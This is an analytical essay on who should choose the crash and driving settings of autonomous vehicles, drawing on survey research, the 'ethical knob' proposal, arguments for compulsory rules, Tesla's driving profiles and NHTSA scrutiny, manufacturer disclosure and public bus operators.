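The best-known evidence on what owners would choose comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. The researchers ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans, paying them 25 cents each.

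| People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative, or one that would protect you both? (1–100) | Median of 19 for the first, 50 for the second |
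| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | Should the law require such a sacrifice? (0–100) | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with it, 59 without |

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people agreed that cars should minimise deaths, but each had a reason to ride in one that protected its passengers. A law would normally solve such a problem, but a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might lead to more of them, because people who refused the regulated cars would keep driving themselves.

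A law on sacrificing passengers could do more harm than good if it put off even a small share of buyers. For a rough estimate, suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year and driverless cars 20 over the same distance. If the law prevented 1% of those 20 deaths, it would save one life every five years. If it also led more than one buyer in 400 to keep driving themselves, the extra deaths would outnumber the lives saved.

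The surveys were done before driverless taxis were common anywhere, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might change. The last comparison may also exaggerate the effect of a law, because participants knew that the regulated car might sacrifice them, or in some versions their child, but were left to imagine how the unregulated one would behave.

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found a smaller gap between what people wanted all cars to do and what they would buy themselves. They surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 55% wanted all cars to save the most people, and 46% would buy such a car. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 57% would buy such a car.

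Answers changed when people thought about their families. If a young relative would often be a passenger, the share of British participants choosing a car that protects its occupants rose from 23% to 57%. If the relative would often be on foot, half chose the car that protects pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues may therefore have partly measured concern for relatives, which can favour either passengers or pedestrians.

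Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose a setting would sell the most cars. The last row of this table is calculated from the share who would not buy under any of the three programs.

| Likely to buy a driverless car | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the programs | 74% | 82% |
| If all cars had to protect occupants (Britain) or pedestrians (Japan) | 47% | 60% |
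| Under at least one of the three programs | 77% | 79% |

The evidence for letting owners choose settings is indirect, because nobody was asked how likely they were to buy a car that offered that choice. The 77% and 79% come from questions about a world in which every car follows the same program. Some of those people might not want a car if other owners could choose settings that put them second.

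The newest study suggests that whom a car protects matters less than all this implies. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), 1,032 people in Korea chose between cars that differed in whom they protected, who was liable for an accident, the yearly chance of an accident, whether the owner could personalise the algorithm, and price. Whether a car protected drivers or pedestrians had no significant effect on its appeal. A lower chance of an accident made a car substantially more appealing, as did making the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the driver.

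An average effect near zero can hide two groups who want opposite things, and men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes leaned towards cars that protect the driver. But the design is closer to a real purchase than asking people about their own death, since buyers compare many features at once. Krügel and Uhl found that German participants accepted some risk to themselves for the sake of others, and also suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when the outcomes are risks rather than certainties. Together these results weaken the fear that a law on crash behaviour would keep people away from driverless cars.

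### A dial for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would give the choice to the passenger. Their simplest dial has three positions: altruistic, which always puts other people first; impartial, which minimises deaths; and egoistic, which always puts the passengers first. A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight x between 0 and 1 and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. If swerving endangers the passenger and staying on course endangers a pedestrian, the car compares two scores and takes the path with the lower one:

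- swerve: x × probability that the passenger dies
- stay on course: (1 − x) × probability that the pedestrian dies

| Passenger's weight, x | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it stays on course | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Stay on course |
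| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Stay on course |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.020 and 0.01 | Stay on course |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal and leave it to legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be. A manufacturer that let owners exceed the limit would share liability, and insurers could charge more for selfish settings.

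Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the dial is legal. A driver who kills someone to save his own life can sometimes plead necessity, but a programmer who is in no danger may not be able to. If the passenger sets the dial, the decision belongs to the person whose life is at stake, so the defence might apply again. The argument is weak on timing, because necessity requires a present danger and there is none when somebody adjusts a setting at home. Contissa and colleagues also hold that, because the passenger chooses in advance, the moral difference between killing and letting die cannot excuse what the car does. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should remove that excuse but leave the necessity defence intact.

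Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means. He argues that a car owner can presume a courier agrees to deliver a pizza, but not that the courier agrees to be run over so that the owner's car avoids a truck. European law has largely settled the matter for fully automated vehicles, because its approval rules forbid any setting that ranks people outside the vehicle below its occupants.

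Some researchers still want users to have a choice within limits. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Munich planner's designers call this choice "an important requirement", since countries and individuals may emphasise different principles. Suryana and colleagues score paths from the viewpoints of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. They multiply the result by a factor that shrinks as the weights on these viewpoints become more unequal, and reaches zero if any weight is zero. The factor can flag a lopsided setting, but it is the same for every path, so unless it is zero, it doesn't change which path scores highest.

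### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that letting people choose their own setting would leave everybody less safe, so the state should impose one setting on all. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but if everyone is selfish, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

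Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example of three people in two cars. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own occupants, the average is 1.5 deaths. These figures fit a crash in which one car carries two people and the other carries one, only one car's occupants can survive, and chance decides which car gets to choose. On the same assumptions, and if each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, this is the chance that Johanna, the driver in their example, dies in such a crash:

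| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car determines the outcome, which happens in one crash out of six. In those crashes the selfish setting saves her, so it is better for her in both columns. If everyone reasons this way, they all face a 50% risk instead of 33%.

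The result depends on Johanna being alone only a third of the time. If she always drove alone, she would be certain to die under the compulsory setting but would have an even chance of surviving if everyone were selfish. Anyone who is alone in more than half of such crashes is worse off under the rule. The German commission's condition that a program should lower everybody's risk fails here for the same reason that it failed for the person who always walks to work. The example also leaves out pedestrians, who have no setting and so cannot respond to other people's selfish settings by choosing one themselves.

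The temptation to be selfish may also be very weak. If such a crash happened once in 100 million trips, the selfish setting would lower Johanna's risk by one in 600 million per trip. A slightly higher insurance premium could outweigh that benefit without making any setting compulsory. Many of the people Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed also said they would buy a car that didn't put them first.

Anyone who makes a setting compulsory must also choose the rule it follows. Gogoll and Müller's maxim, which Bracanović quotes, is "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Contissa and colleagues give a case in which this conflicts with another reasonable principle, protecting whoever faces the highest individual risk. Staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% risk. Swerving avoids the highest individual risk but raises expected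 deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues prefer staying on course, since someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 22.5% chance of dying instead of 45%.

Bracanović also rejects compulsory settings. He thinks they would replace people's own moral judgement with the state's. He also thinks they could spread fear, because people would know that any car might sacrifice its occupants or a bystander, much as people would avoid hospitals that killed healthy visitors for their organs. He would program no rule for choosing between lives. This position fits much of the German commission's reasoning and has the same drawback, since the car's default response still determines who gets hurt.

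### Speed profiles on sale

The adjustable settings that drivers can already buy concern speed and lane changes. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. A person must watch the road and intervene when necessary, and is responsible for what the car does. The section of the same name in the Model S manual lists five profiles.

| Profile | How the car drives |
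|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Tesla's Model Y manual has the same list, except that Sloth there means "at or below the speed limit".

In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars whose software could let them roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with an update. Many human drivers roll through stop signs too, but the regulator did not accept that as a reason to program cars to do it.

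Tesla released its Mad Max driving mode to the public in October 2025. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, the company had tried a mode with the same name in 2018 and withdrawn it after a public outcry. Some drivers reported that the new version exceeded speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying the law (Shepardson, 2025). Earlier in October, the agency had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 reports of traffic violations, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and then crashed.

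It is unclear what came of the questions about Mad Max, but the profile is still in Tesla's manual. Owners choose a profile, but Tesla decides how it drives, and the law holds the owner responsible. Owners now have less control in one respect, because Tesla has removed the option to set a maximum speed. According to News18a, some have since struggled to find a profile that suits them and keeps to the limit. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy called the old setting an "anti-pattern", meaning a bad design habit. Some owners say that Standard drives too fast, that Mad Max sometimes stays below the limit, and that the profiles change from one update to the next. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*, a copy of Tesla's 2026 release notes, the software sets the speed based on the profile, the limit and the surrounding traffic, and the driver is responsible for it at all times.

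These profiles shift risk onto other people, even though none of them is an ethical knob that specifies whom the car should hit. If two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one at 30 mph and the other at 35, the faster car is still travelling at √(35² − 30²) = 18 mph where the slower one stops. Its driver saves time, but a pedestrian standing there gets hit. Owners therefore have a good claim to choose how gently their car accelerates on an empty road, but a much weaker claim to choose how fast it passes a school.

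The regulator's answer about responsibility no longer works when there is no driver. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. If they do, no customer can be blamed for picking the wrong profile. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and records no crashes. The petition's evidence was three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

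### What manufacturers disclose

When neither the owner nor the law makes a choice, the manufacturer does, and it rarely explains how. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the academic literature on self-driving vehicles with industry reports. Trolley problems dominated the academic discussion of ethics. The industry reports did not address them, although some alluded to extreme situations where a crash is unavoidable. Companies wrote at length about safety and cybersecurity, agreed that accidents would still happen, and differed over how much authority to give remote operators.

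Martins Martinho Bessa concludes that companies seem to favour the design with the lowest risk of liability, which relies on traffic rules, quick investigations and software for avoiding collisions. This is sensible, since avoiding a crash is better than choosing a victim, but it is also a decision rule. A company that worries mainly about being sued has more reason to protect a pedestrian on a crossing than one who is breaking the law, such as Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The reports contain only what companies were willing to publish, so we cannot tell from them what the vehicles would do.

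Mercedes-Benz's experience in 2016 may help explain the silence. The press quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, as saying that its cars would save the people inside first. After an outcry, the parent company, Daimler, disputed that interpretation and said neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push manufacturers towards protecting passengers, since passengers choose which car to buy or rent. An expert whom Milford and colleagues interviewed said several companies did take that position.

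### When the operator is a public body

A dial makes little sense on a bus, because passengers may want different settings. The number of people on board would also matter more than the setting. Contissa and colleagues multiply each side's score by the number of people at risk on that side. With x at 0.6, the car in their example swerves to spare one pedestrian when it carries one passenger. With four passengers and two pedestrians, at the same individual risks, it stays on course. If twenty bus passengers each faced the same risk as one pedestrian, the bus would put the pedestrian first only if her life counted more than twenty times as much as a passenger's.

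Gogoll and Müller's argument also changes for buses. A bus usually carries more people than it endangers, so when everyone's life is at stake, protecting the passengers and minimising deaths usually lead to the same choice. The operator therefore has little to gain from a selfish setting, and a compulsory rule to minimise deaths would put most of the burden on people outside the bus. The two principles conflict over braking, where a pedestrian usually has far more to lose than the passengers, and a rule that put passengers first would do serious harm.

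Bus operators, not passengers, choose the vehicle, so surveys of car buyers are little help in deciding who should set the rule for buses. A public operator has a better claim to set it than a manufacturer or a single owner, because it answers to people outside the bus as well as on board. Local people can also take part, as they did in the British workshops on self-driving buses.

A public operator may still leave the hardest decision to someone else, as Transport for London did when it let manufacturers decide whether to cap braking force. An operator that wants to use its authority could use the purchase contract to set the level of certainty required before a bus brakes hard and the maximum braking force while people are standing, and publish both figures. If the software learned to drive from examples and has no such settings, the contract could instead specify how the bus must perform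 in tests. The law's minimum standards would still apply.
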